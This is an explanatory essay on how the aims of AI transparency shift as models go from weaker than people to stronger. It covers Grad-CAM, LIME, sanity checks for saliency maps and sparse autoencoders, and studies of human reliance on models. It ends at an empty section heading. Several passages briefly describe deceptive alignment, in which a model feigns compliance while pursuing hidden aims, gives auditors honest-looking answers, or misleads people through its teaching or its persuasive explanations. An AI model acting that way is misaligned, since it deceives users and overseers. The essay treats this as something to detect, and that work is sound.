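# How the purpose of AI transparency changes as models go from weaker than people to stronger

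## What is transparency, and why would its purpose depend on how capable the model is?

Transparency in artificial intelligence is the degree to which people can find out how and why a model produces its outputs. Any method of finding out counts, from running the model on thousands of test cases to measuring what happens inside it while it works. People want transparency for different reasons. A programmer may be looking for a fault, a doctor may want to know whether to follow a diagnosis, and a safety team may want to rule out that the model is misleading them. Which reason matters most may depend on how capable the model is, an idea that a 2017 paper on image recognition states plainly in three sentences.

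### Outside and inside a model

The models discussed here are neural networks, which are large arithmetic procedures arranged in layers. Text or an image goes in as a list of numbers, each layer computes a new list from the one before, and the last list gives the answer, such as a label for a picture or the next word of a sentence. The weights are settings that determine how strongly each number in one layer affects the numbers in the next. Training adjusts the weights until the network does well on examples, and after that they normally stay the same for every input. The activations are the numbers the layers compute for a particular input, so they differ between a photograph of a cat and a photograph of a dog.

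Engineers choose a model's training procedure, but they don't write its weights by hand. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, the procedure determines how a model learns, not what it learns. An engineer can have every weight on disk and still have no idea why the model gave a certain answer. Barez and colleagues call the difference between what models can do and what people understand about how they do it the "interpretability gap", and they warn that it may widen as models grow.

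Interpretability is narrower than transparency because it covers only research that explains a model's behaviour from what happens inside it. A company that lets outsiders test its model increases transparency without doing interpretability research. Methods for studying models divide similarly into black-box and white-box. Black-box methods use only a model's inputs, outputs and written reasoning, including its chain of thought, the step-by-step text that many current models write before they answer or act. White-box methods use the model's activations or weights. One common white-box tool is the probe, a small classifier that researchers train to detect a single property from a model's activations, such as whether a sentence is about the past. Another is the saliency map, a picture that marks the parts of an input that most influenced the output.

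White-box methods require access to a model's internals, which most people don't have. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) observe in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* that most interpretability methods need the weights and activations, which the owners of the most powerful models often keep private. A hospital that rents a model, for example, usually can't look inside it, although the company that built it can.

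Looking inside a model does not guarantee a faithful explanation, meaning one that describes the process the model actually used. A model can give a fluent but false account of its own reasoning, and a researcher can infer more from a probe than its results support. Barez and colleagues list false confidence from partial or mistaken understanding among the risks of interpretability.

### Five reasons for wanting to know

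Debugging means finding out where and why a model goes wrong. *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, from the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs reasoning tests for AI, is a good example. The team downloaded the logs of the two models' attempts at its public puzzle games. It then wrote a strategy for each game to serve as ground truth, which is a correct answer that does not come from the model under study, and had AI coding tools compare the models' reasoning with that strategy and pick out the failures. This was all black-box work that required no access to the models' activations.

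Users have to decide when to trust a model. Transparency should help them rely on it appropriately, which means following the model when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. Increasing trust is not the aim, since a user can trust a bad model. Orgad and colleagues give the example of a radiologist who needs to know whether an AI-assisted diagnosis depends on clinically relevant features. A map of which pixels influenced the diagnosis is not enough to establish this.

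Transparency for the sake of accountability also serves people who may never use the model. If a bank's model turns down a loan application, the applicant, and perhaps a regulator, will want a reason they can contest and someone who has to answer for the decision. A regulator may care more about the pattern of refusals than about a single one, and Orgad and colleagues describe policymakers as relying on summaries of a whole system's fairness or compliance.

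Knowledge extraction means learning from a model something that people did not know. Orgad and colleagues cite a study by Schut and others, who used patterns in a model's activations to find chess concepts that were new to people and that human players could learn.

That leaves deception detection, which means finding out whether a model is misleading the people who use or supervise it. This is usually done in an alignment audit, an investigation of a model for hidden aims or unwanted behaviour, mostly before release. Anthropic examined internal activations during a 2025 safety audit of its model Claude. Auditors have reason to look inside a model because one with a hidden aim might give them exactly the answers that an honest model would give. Orgad and colleagues argue that nobody can fully establish what a model is trying to achieve without interpretability. But Barez and colleagues say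 it is not clear that current interpretability methods are suitable or sufficient for the failures that behavioural tests miss.

### The three-stage claim

*Grad-CAM*, the 2017 paper by Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, is mostly about a technique for drawing saliency maps for networks that process images. The introduction motivates this work with the claim that transparency is useful at three stages of AI's evolution.

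When AI is significantly weaker than people and not yet reliable enough to deploy, as in visual question answering, where a program answers written questions about a photograph, the goal of transparency is to identify failure modes so that researchers can focus their effort where it will help most. When AI is on a par with people and reliable enough to deploy, as in image classification on a set of categories with sufficient training data, the goal is to establish appropriate trust and confidence among users. When AI is significantly stronger than people, as in chess or Go, the goal is machine teaching, in which the machine teaches people how to make better decisions.

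The paper does not spell out why the purpose would change, but the reasoning is simple. When a model is poor, transparency is useful for showing where it fails. Once the model is right about as often as its user, failures are rarer and the user's difficulty is telling which individual answers are wrong. Suppose the model is then right 95 times in 100 and the user 70 times. Unless the user can tell which five answers are wrong, overriding the model will mostly make things worse, and the best remaining use of an explanation is to learn from it.

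Selvaraju and colleagues used their maps for debugging, showing that some seemingly unreasonable predictions had reasonable explanations and exposing bias in a dataset. They also ran studies with people that bear on trust, in which the maps helped untrained users tell a stronger network from a weaker one even when the two made identical predictions. None of the contributions they list concerns teaching, so their claim about models stronger than people was a forecast.

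### What the claim takes for granted

The paper's claim is much more plausible if each task goes through the "stages of Artificial Intelligence (AI) evolution" separately, although the phrase suggests that AI as a whole does. The paper's own examples were at different stages in 2017, when visual question answering was weak, image classification was about as good as people, and Go programs were better than anyone alive.

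Selvaraju and colleagues also need a person who can judge the explanation. This is easy for a question about a photograph, because anyone who looks can see what colour the bus is. Chess and Go are harder for people, but every game ends in a result, so a student who has picked up an idea from a Go program can try it and see whether it wins. Many other tasks, such as giving advice on economic policy, produce no such clear result. A person who is worse than the model at one of these tasks has neither the right answer nor a quick way to test the advice, and may be unable to tell a deep insight from a plausible mistake. Researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for methods meant to let weaker overseers supervise stronger models correctly. An overseer is the person or system that checks a model's work and can correct or stop it.

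Another concern is whether the model is honest. In 2017, nobody had reason to worry that an image classifier was trying to mislead them, and if a saliency map was wrong, the method was at fault. Barez and colleagues, writing in 2026, worry about deceptive alignment, where a model behaves as its trainers wish while pursuing some other aim. They argue that standard behavioural safeguards are not robust to it, including training on human feedback and red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour. If such a model were also the teacher, it could use machine teaching to mislead people effectively.

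Neither deception nor accountability appears in the three stages. The absence of accountability is easier to explain, because the need for it hardly depends on capability. A bank that refuses someone a loan has the same reasons to justify the decision whether its model is weak or strong. The absence of deception is more serious. The case for looking for deception grows with capability, since a more capable model could mislead people more effectively, and it grows fastest in the range where Selvaraju and colleagues expected people to learn from models.

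The claim also links deployment to ability: weak models stay in the laboratory, and models on a par with people are released. The evidence does not fit this well. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the group's standard for an employee, including the two that top its index of general capability, both of which are already available to the public. So people need help judging how far to trust models that are still below the human standard. Developers also need to keep debugging models long after they pass it. Orgad and colleagues note that some failures, including hallucination (confident false statements) and bias, persist or even get worse as models get larger.

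### Better than whom, and at what?

Capability level is therefore better defined as how well a model does a given task compared with the people who do or oversee it. The model's level can be below theirs, about equal or above. A transition is a move up from one of these levels to the next on a single task.

The definition has to include the task because the abilities of the strongest models of late 2026 are uneven. In November the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's Claude, produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. Yet under standard conditions, the best models still fall short of the human mark on the puzzle games discussed in *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), which also mentions the proof. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the company's puzzlement that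 GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved a longstanding conjecture in mathematics, scored so low on the same games.

The games make up a test called ARC-AGI-3. It has 135 environments, and the player, human or machine, gets no instructions and has to work out both the rules and the goal. According to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, a score of 100% means that an AI finished every level at least as efficiently as the median human player. On the standard set-up, Faisal reports, Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 81.2% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra gets 70.3%. (The summary table in ARC Prize's *Results* lists higher figures for both, but it does not separate the standard set-up from another one.)

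ARC Prize's standard set-up lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The alternative, the "Provider Adapter", lets the model use memory features that its maker designed, and with it GPT-6.2 Astra scores 100%. The gap between the two set-ups was even wider for its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives that model's best scores as 62.7% on the standard set-up and 99.9% with the adapter. With the adapter, it also needed fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. Whether GPT-6 Astra is below or above people at these games therefore depends on the software around it. Observers also see less of how the model plays in the set-up where it beats people, because the reasoning that the adapter preserves between moves is hidden from ARC Prize, whereas the standard notes are visible.

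"People" is also ambiguous. ARC Prize tested 458 members of the public, and at least two players beat each environment, though not the same two every time. But its table for the 25 public games adds up to only 145 complete solutions in 342 attempts, and 12 of the 14 people who tried one game failed to finish it. The median that sets the 100% mark comes only from players who finished the level, so a model that scores 70% is below that mark but may well be ahead of many of the people who tried.

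The overseer belongs in the definition for a similar reason. First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on research mathematics, brought together thirty expert reviewers for two days to grade five systems' solutions to ten problems. They judged seven of GPT-6 Astra's answers correct, but found adequate citations in only four of its ten solutions. To those reviewers, the model is something like a gifted colleague who cites sources poorly. Someone who stopped studying mathematics after school could not check any of its solutions. Likewise, a diagnostic model can be as good at reading scans as the radiologist who uses it and far better than the patient. The radiologist needs to know when to overrule the model, while the patient lacks the expertise to do so and has more use for someone to hold responsible.

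Several purposes therefore apply to one model at the same time. In a single week, GPT-6.2 Astra's developers might study why it wasted moves in a puzzle game while a manager decides which reports to leave to it, a mathematician tries to learn a technique from one of its proofs, and an auditor checks whether any of its visible behaviour is faked. The balance among these purposes can change as models improve, because the overseer is the weaker party on more and more tasks, and purposes that assume a competent human judge become harder to serve. Whether models also become easier or harder to interpret as they improve is a separate question, on which the interpretability researcher Chris Olah offered a conjecture in 2019.

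## How does transparency help fix a model that is worse than people?

Debugging is easiest when the person doing it already knows the right answer. If a network labels a photograph of a husky "wolf", anyone who knows dogs can see the mistake. The developer then has to find the cause and change the model or its training data. Selvaraju and colleagues had this kind of debugging in mind when they wrote about models weaker than people, and their own method, Grad-CAM, shows how an explanation can help.

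### How Grad-CAM draws its map

Grad-CAM explains convolutional networks, which slide small pattern detectors across an image. Each detector produces a feature map, a grid of activations that are high where its pattern occurs and low elsewhere. Grad-CAM normally uses the last convolutional layer. Detectors there respond to fairly meaningful things, such as parts of objects, and their feature maps still record where those things are, information that later layers lose.

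Suppose someone wants to know why a network gave a photograph a high score for "cat". Grad-CAM takes four steps:

1. For every cell of every feature map, compute the gradient of the cat score, which is how fast the score would rise if the activation in that cell rose slightly.
2. Average the gradients within each feature map. The average is that map's weight.
3. Multiply each feature map by its weight and add the results together, cell by cell.
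4. Set negative values to zero, an operation known as ReLU.

In symbols, with $y$ for the class score, $A^k_{ij}$ for the activation in row $i$ and column $j$ of feature map $k$, and $Z$ for the number of cells in a map:

$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y}{\partial A^k_{ij}} \qquad\qquad L = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\right)$$

Here $\alpha_k$ is the weight and $L$ is the finished saliency map.

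A toy network might have two feature maps of four cells each, where map 1 responds to striped fur and map 2 to floppy ears. Each map's weight is the average of its gradients. The gradients for map 1 are 0.8, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.2, so its weight is 0.5. Those for map 2 are −0.5, −1.5, −1 and −1, so its weight is −1.

| Cell | Map 1 (stripes) | Map 2 (floppy ears) | Weighted sum | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
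| Top left | 4 | 0 | 0.5 × 4 − 1 × 0 = 2 | 2 |
| Top right | 2 | 1 | 0.5 × 2 − 1 × 1 = 0 | 0 |
| Bottom left | 2 | 0 | 0.5 × 2 − 1 × 0 = 1 | 1 |
| Bottom right | 0 | 3 | 0.5 × 0 − 1 × 3 = −3 | 0 |

The saliency map is brightest at the top left, half as bright at the bottom left and blank on the right. The −3 at the bottom right is evidence against "cat", probably because there is a dog there, and the last step removes it. Selvaraju and colleagues found that without that step, the maps sometimes spread beyond the object. The real grids in their networks were 14 by 14, so a map looks like a blurry patch when stretched over a photograph.

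The averaging makes Grad-CAM an approximation. In the toy network, the cat score is three times as sensitive to floppy ears at the top right as at the top left, but the method treats the two cells alike. To see how much this matters, Selvaraju and colleagues covered up patches of 2,510 images and measured how the class score changed. The rank correlation between these changes and the Grad-CAM maps was 0.254, where 1 would be perfect agreement. This is a weak match, though better than the existing methods they tried.

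### Snow and hairstyles

The best-known demonstration of debugging by explanation uses a different method, LIME, introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016). This black-box method hides different parts of an input, records how the prediction changes, and fits a simple model that imitates the original on similar inputs.

"Why Should I Trust You?" tests whether LIME helps people notice a fault in a classifier that was made bad on purpose. The classifier was trained to tell wolves from huskies on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like. Then 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course saw ten of its predictions. Eight were correct, one was a husky in snow labelled "wolf",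 and one was a wolf without snow labelled "husky". Before seeing any explanations, 10 of the 27 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a feature it might be using. After they saw LIME's explanations of the same images, 3 trusted the classifier and 25 mentioned snow.

The change is large, but the study was small and had no comparison group that simply looked at the photographs for longer. *LIMEtree*, a 2020 paper on a related method, also questions how sound the snow explanation was. LIME hid a patch by filling it with its average colour, but a patch of snow filled this way still looks a lot like snow. The fault itself was real, since Ribeiro and colleagues had planted it and checked it on the other 60 photographs.

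In another experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues had crowd workers improve a program that sorted online posts into "Christianity" and "atheism". The program got 94% right on posts from its own collection but only 57.3% on web pages from elsewhere, because it relied on details such as authors' names. The workers were shown the words behind its predictions and asked to delete any that seemed irrelevant. After three rounds, which took about 11 minutes in all, the retrained versions did much better on the web pages. The workers had never seen those pages and had no training in machine learning, but they knew that an author's name has little to do with religion.

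Selvaraju and colleagues made a similar repair to a classifier that labelled people in photographs as doctors or nurses. They had trained it on the top 250 results for each word from an image search engine. It did well on validation images but scored 82% on a test of how well it generalised. Grad-CAM maps showed that it was relying on faces and hairstyles, and it had labelled several female doctors as nurses and male nurses as doctors. The researchers then checked the training images and found that 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. They added female doctors and male nurses, kept the number of images per class the same, and retrained. The new classifier scored 90% on a more balanced test set. Counting the men and women in the training images would have exposed the same problem, but the maps gave the researchers a reason to count them.

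### Maps that barely depend on the model

In all these cases the explanation seemed plausible and pointed to a real fault. But a saliency map can look plausible without having much to do with the model. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed a simple test, which replaces a trained image network's weights with random numbers, one layer after another, starting from the output. This destroys what the network has learned, so a map that explains its decisions should change as well.

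Grad-CAM's maps and plain gradients changed when the researchers randomised the network. The maps from Guided Backpropagation, which traces gradients back to individual pixels and discards negative values on the way, stayed the same however much of the network they randomised. So did the maps from Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies Grad-CAM's maps by Guided Backpropagation's to get finer detail. This matters because Selvaraju and colleagues had used Guided Grad-CAM in their 2017 paper to analyse a network's mistakes.

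Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on randomly shuffled labels, which forces a network to memorise its training examples. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted sensible-looking parts of handwritten digits. Some of the maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without a trained model. A person judging by eye could easily accept a bird's outline as a good explanation of the answer "bird".

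*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, a 2021 reply, found that the test's results depend on the images. Guided Backpropagation passed modified tests that used pictures containing several objects, only one of which determined the label. So failing the original test is a reason to suspect a method, but it does not prove the method useless on every task.

With medical images, another difficulty is deciding what to compare a saliency map with. Harvard Catalyst's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time* describes a study in which seven saliency methods did worse than radiologists at locating the signs of ten conditions on X-rays. That is a good reason not to use the maps to confirm a diagnosis, but it is harder to interpret for debugging. If a model relies on the wrong part of the X-ray, a faithful map should highlight a different area than the radiologist does.

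### Cues that nobody suspects

Ribeiro and colleagues' students saw an image of a husky in snow that was already marked as a mistake, but an engineer checking a new model usually has no such hint. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied this harder case by planting false cues in training images: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes, or a slight blur in the background. In one dataset, the tag appeared on the hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty.

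They checked whether each model had learned its cue by adding the cue to other images. They counted a model as faulty if this switched its prediction to the associated class more than 85% of the time, and as normal if it did so less than 10% of the time.

When the researchers knew about the tag and tested images containing it, four saliency methods mostly highlighted it. On the hand X-rays, the maps scored between 0.65 and 0.81 for similarity to an ideal map that marked only the tag, where 1 means identical. But maps of normal models, which ignored the tag, still scored between 0.46 and 0.61. Saliency maps can apparently highlight a conspicuous object whether or not the model uses it. The methods did poorly on the blur even when the researchers knew it was there.

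They also asked 200 people to rate, from 1 to 5, how likely they would be to recommend a classifier of dog breeds. Among participants who had not been warned about possible false cues, the median rating for a faulty model was 4 without explanations and 3 with any of the three kinds tested. The explanations made people more hesitant, but not enough to reject the model. Among participants who had been warned, only concept activation brought the median down to 2. This method measures how much a prediction depends on a concept that the user specifies, such as stripes.

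This study did not test Grad-CAM, and *Explainer Divergence Scores*, a reply from the same year, argues that some explanations may reveal unsuspected cues. Still, the result fits the earlier successes, since people do well with explanations when they have an idea of what might be wrong.

### Explanations that could turn out to be false

Much of the work from 2025 and 2026 addresses these problems by requiring explanations to make claims that a test could prove wrong. *From Explainable to Explained AI*, a 2025 paper on testing explanations, defines an explanation as a description in words that predicts the model's output. Its example is a classifier of camels and cows that has learned to tell deserts from meadows instead. This explanation predicts that the model will label a cow in a desert "camel", so it is wrong if the model labels it "cow". A heat map highlighting the sand makes no such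 prediction until someone puts one into words.

Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, argue that debugging depends on this property, called falsifiability. They imagine a translation model whose training examples mention only male doctors, and a neuron that is active whenever the model outputs a masculine Spanish word for "doctor". The neuron might respond to the profession, which would be a bias, or to the doctor being male, which would be harmless. Both explanations fit all the training data, so an engineer who tries to remove the supposed bias without testing the model on a sentence about a female doctor may damage something the model needs.

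Lee and colleagues report some repairs that worked. In one, medical experts corrected the concepts that a model used to assess knee arthritis, and its performance improved significantly. But they judge that none of four common families of methods, including sparse autoencoders, yet meets all their standards. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks a model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once, in the hope that each matches a concept. Changing one of these features often affects several behaviours or works on some inputs but not others. In one case, a feature linked to refusing requests in chat did not carry over to ordinary web text.

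Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, applied the logic of the 2018 test to this newer tool. They generated artificial activations from 3,200 known features, and three of four leading designs recovered only 7–9% of them in the more realistic setting, despite reproducing the activations fairly well. On real language models, they compared ordinary sparse autoencoders with versions whose important parts stayed at or near random values. The random versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for the ordinary ones, and 0.73 against 0.72 when used to edit the model's behaviour. High scores on these measures are therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the concepts a model uses.

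Practice lags behind these standards. *Position: Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods. Just over half wanted to debug models, and 44.1% said they didn't know how to check an explanation's quality. The same share said the methods had helped significantly, but it is hard to know how much weight to give this when many respondents didn't know how to check the explanations. Orgad and colleagues suggest a more practical standard, that an explanation should lead to a better repair than simple alternatives such as rewriting the prompt or training the model further. They cite a benchmark on which those alternatives often beat interpretability methods at steering language models.

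### When the model catches up

The successful repairs above depended on people recognising by eye that the answer was wrong and that the cue was irrelevant. Both become harder to recognise as the model improves.

Suppose a radiologist and a model answer the same yes-or-no question about each scan and make mistakes independently. If the radiologist is right 90% of the time and the model 60%, they disagree on 42% of scans. The radiologist is right in about six out of seven of those disagreements, so most of them are model errors worth investigating. If the model is also right 90% of the time, they disagree on 18% of scans, and each is right in half of those cases. The radiologist's disagreement is then no longer good evidence that the model has made a mistake.

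Irrelevant cues also become harder to recognise. Snow is obviously not part of a wolf, but *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space*, a 2025 paper on medical imaging, notes that networks can exploit cues in scans that are not obvious to people. When a map highlights an area that a radiologist would normally ignore, the model may be using a quirk of the scanner or a sign of disease that radiologists have missed, and the map looks the same in both cases.

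Controlled interventions are more reliable than judging by eye because they produce a measurement. An engineer who knows none of the diagnoses can add a hospital tag to a thousand X-rays and count how many predictions change. *RoentMod*, a 2025 system for editing chest X-rays, applies this idea with synthetic changes to the images. Comparing two versions of a model is useful for similar reasons. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) describes earlier work at OpenAI that compared a model before and after a harmful round of training, starting with the internal features whose activations had changed most.

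Planted faults also remain useful however capable the model is, because whoever plants a fault knows what it is. Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026) propose a benchmark based on this principle in *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs*, but have not yet reported results. They would break a program that has learned by trial and error, for instance by making a data centre's temperature sensor read 5°C too high. An AI coding agent would then try to repair the program with the help of an explanation method, and the method's score would be the repaired program's performance. Another agent would attempt the same repair without an explanation method, to show whether the explanations had helped. The benchmark doesn't require anyone to find the explanation convincing, but it does need a task with a reliable score, and success on planted faults may not carry over to faults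 that nobody has thought to plant.

Interventions have a similar limit. Somebody has to think of the tag before adding it to the X-rays, and Adebayo and colleagues point out in their 2022 paper that deciding a cue is spurious takes expertise in the subject. If an experiment establishes that a model relies on a faint texture in the lung, the radiologist may not know whether that reliance is medically justified.

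## Do explanations help people rely on a model about as good as they are?

When a radiologist and a model are equally good at reading scans, each can catch some of the other's mistakes. This works only if the radiologist relies on the model appropriately, overriding its mistakes and nothing else. Nobody can do this perfectly without already knowing the answers, so researchers compare the accuracy of people working alone, the model working alone, and people who see the model's advice before making the final decision. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) calls the result complementary performance when people with the model are more accurate than both the people alone and the model alone. If they beat only the people alone, the model would have been more accurate without them.

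### Who is right when they disagree?

Suppose again that a person and a model answer a yes-or-no question about each scan and make mistakes independently, but that the person is right 80% of the time. If the model is also right 80% of the time, they disagree on 32% of scans, and each is right on half of those.

If the model's accuracy improves to 90%, the person alone is right on 8% of scans and the model alone on 18%, so the person is right in about 31% of disagreements. If the model is right 99% of the time, those figures are 0.8% and 19.8%, and the person is right in about 4% of disagreements.

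In general, if the person's accuracy is $h$ and the model's is $m$, the odds that the person is right in a disagreement are the person's own odds of being right divided by the model's:

$$\frac{P(\text{person right}\mid\text{disagreement})}{P(\text{model right}\mid\text{disagreement})}=\frac{h/(1-h)}{m/(1-m)}$$

For a person who is right 80% of the time, the top of the fraction is 4. The bottom rises from 4 to 9 to 99 as the model improves.

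A person who overrode the model in every disagreement would end up with their own accuracy of 80%. To do better than the model, they need some sign of which disagreements are the model's mistakes. An explanation that looks wrong could be that sign if explanations look wrong more often when the model is wrong than when it is right. How much more often they must look wrong depends on how far ahead of the person the model is.

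| Model's accuracy | Share of cases with disagreement | Person right in a disagreement | Explanations must look wrong this many times as often when the model is wrong | Best possible accuracy together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 32% | 50% | more than 1 | 96% |
| 90% | 26% | 31% | more than 2.25 | 98% |
| 99% | 20.6% | 4% | more than 24.75 | 99.8% |

Suppose the radiologist finds fault with 90% of the explanations for the model's wrong answers. If the model is right 90% of the time, overriding it when they disagree and find fault with its explanation improves accuracy as long as they also find fault with fewer than 40% of the explanations for right answers they disagree with. If the model is right 99% of the time, that share has to stay below about 3.6%. This is hard because people who disagree with an answer are already inclined to find fault with the argument for it. The possible gain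 over the model alone also shrinks, from at most 9 percentage points to at most 0.9.

In practice, mistakes are seldom independent. If the model and the radiologist tend to misread the same scans, the radiologist will be right in a smaller share of disagreements with a better model than the table shows. Even if the two never made the same mistake, the radiologist would be right in only a third of disagreements with the 90% model and about 5% with the 99% model.

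### Experiments with equally good partners

Bansal and colleagues listed eight early studies that seemed to show that explanations improve people's decisions. In each, people did better with the model and its explanations than alone, but the model did better still by itself. In one study, crowd workers tried to spot deceptive hotel reviews. They got 51.1% right alone and 74.6% with help, while the model got 87.0% by itself. This is weak evidence of appropriate reliance, since anything that makes people agree with a much better model will raise their score, even an uninformative explanation.

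Bansal and colleagues therefore set up three tasks in which people and the model were about equally good. Crowd workers judged whether beer reviews were positive or negative, did the same for book reviews, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. The researchers chose 50 reviews of each kind so that the model was right on 84% of them, and paid a bonus for scores above 90%, which nobody could reach by copying the model. Some participants saw the model's answer and its confidence as a percentage. Others also saw an explanation, which highlighted influential words or phrases in the reviews or gave a short written argument for the logic questions.

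On the beer reviews, people scored 82% alone and the model scored 84%. People who saw the model's answer and confidence scored 89%, better than either alone, and those who also saw which words had led to the answer scored 88%. Explanations made no significant difference on book reviews or logic questions either. On beer reviews and logic questions, they made people more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong, so the two effects roughly cancelled out. On book reviews, explanations of the model's answer instead raised accuracy by about 5 points when the model was wrong, perhaps because most people could see its mistakes on those reviews for themselves.

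Better explanations didn't solve the problem. Phrases one of the researchers picked by hand worked no better than the automatic highlighting. An adaptive version showed the case for both answers whenever the model's confidence was low. People then agreed less often with the model's low-confidence answers, but their accuracy did not improve significantly. Participants' comments suggest a reason. In the sample the researchers analysed, 138 people mentioned using the explanations, but only 17 described using them to check the model's reasoning. Others used the highlighting to read faster.

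The confidence scores, by contrast, were a usable warning sign. The model was wrong on eight of the 50 beer reviews, and seven of those eight were in the less confident half of its answers, compared with 18 of the 42 it got right. Low confidence was therefore about twice as common among wrong answers as among right ones. If the same ratio held when the person and the model disagreed, it would be high enough to justify overriding an equally good model's low-confidence answers, but slightly too low in the table's example of a 90% model and an 80% person.

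With images, the results depend on how much the users know. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation*, showed 320 members of the public images with a classifier's label and confidence, and asked whether each label was correct. The baseline was a rule that accepted a label whenever the classifier's confidence passed a set threshold. On ImageNet, a standard collection of pictures in 1,000 mostly familiar categories, this rule was right 80.79% of the time. People shown the image, label and confidence reached 84.79%, and people also shown a heat map reached up to 88.77%.

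One of the three kinds of heat map tested marked only the most conspicuous object in the picture and used no information from the classifier, yet people who saw it also beat the classifier by at least about 6 points. Much of the heat maps' benefit may therefore have come from prompting people to look more carefully, or from making them more willing to reject labels, since users of this map rejected more labels than others did.

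The same classifier's labels for dog breeds were harder for people to judge. The classifier alone was right 81.14% of the time, while people who saw its confidence, with or without a heat map, were right 76.45% of the time. Showing people the three most similar training photographs of the predicted breed raised their accuracy to 82.88%. The photographs showed users what the breed looks like, and a heat map over the dog's head is little use to someone who doesn't know that.

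Colin, Fel and colleagues (2022), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, tested whether saliency maps help people understand a model, which should make its mistakes easier to anticipate. Their 1,150 participants studied a classifier's predictions, with or without maps, and then tried to predict its output on new images shown without maps. On a version of the husky and wolf problem, people trained with Grad-CAM predicted the classifier correctly 84.1% of the time in the last round, against 62.9% for people trained without maps. But on photographs of kit foxes and red foxes, half of which the classifier had mislabelled, none of the six methods helped. Colin and colleagues suspect that the maps fail when two classes look alike, because a map can show that the ears matter but not which feature of the ears matters. A user deciding whether to override a good model is more likely to face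 a problem like the foxes, since developers can find and remove a cue as obvious as the snow in the husky and wolf images.

### What happens when the model pulls ahead

The largest test of the arithmetic is *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which combined 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. It measured effects with Hedges' g, the gap between two average scores in standard deviations, corrected for small samples. People with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64, but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23.

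That average combines two opposite results. When people alone were better than the AI, the combination beat both, by 0.46. When the AI alone was better, the combination did worse than the AI by 0.54. In over 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input. Explanations from the AI made no significant difference.

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the split with an experiment that used the same design for different tasks, with an AI that was right 73% of the time. On bird photographs, people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. On fake hotel reviews, they scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, which was worse than always following the AI. If the person's and the AI's errors on the hotel reviews were independent, people would have been right in about 31% of disagreements, the same as in the example of an 80% person and a 90% model. The result depends on the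 gap between person and model, so even a mediocre model can be too far ahead of people who are close to guessing.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. That may be true, but part of the explanation is that when people are more accurate than the AI, most of their overrides will be right even if they aren't especially good at spotting its errors.

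Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to search the literature and extract the data from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.35. The second figure comes from only 54 experiments, because most researchers hadn't measured how well the AI did by itself.

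The update also found that people gained more over working alone in experiments where the AI explained its answers than in those where it didn't. This analysis was exploratory and can't show that the explanations caused the larger gain. If they did, the result would fit Bansal and colleagues' finding that explanations make people agree with the AI more, which raises their accuracy when the AI is more accurate than they are. In those cases, following the AI every time might have raised their accuracy further.

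Explanations can also make people rely on language models more, and expressions of uncertainty can make them rely less, according to the literature summary in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025). A language model can also make an explanation more or less persuasive without changing the answer. For *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), researchers prompted a model to justify its predictions with different degrees of persuasiveness, and the most extreme versions contained exaggerated and manipulative language. People who judge an answer by how convincing its explanation sounds are then responding partly to the prompt. However, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a study of fact-checking, describes previous findings on explanations and reliance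 as conflicting. It compares the usual argument for a verdict with an explanation of why the model is unsure. The second kind is closer to the information that users of confidence scores found helpful.

### A doctor at 36% and a system at 83%

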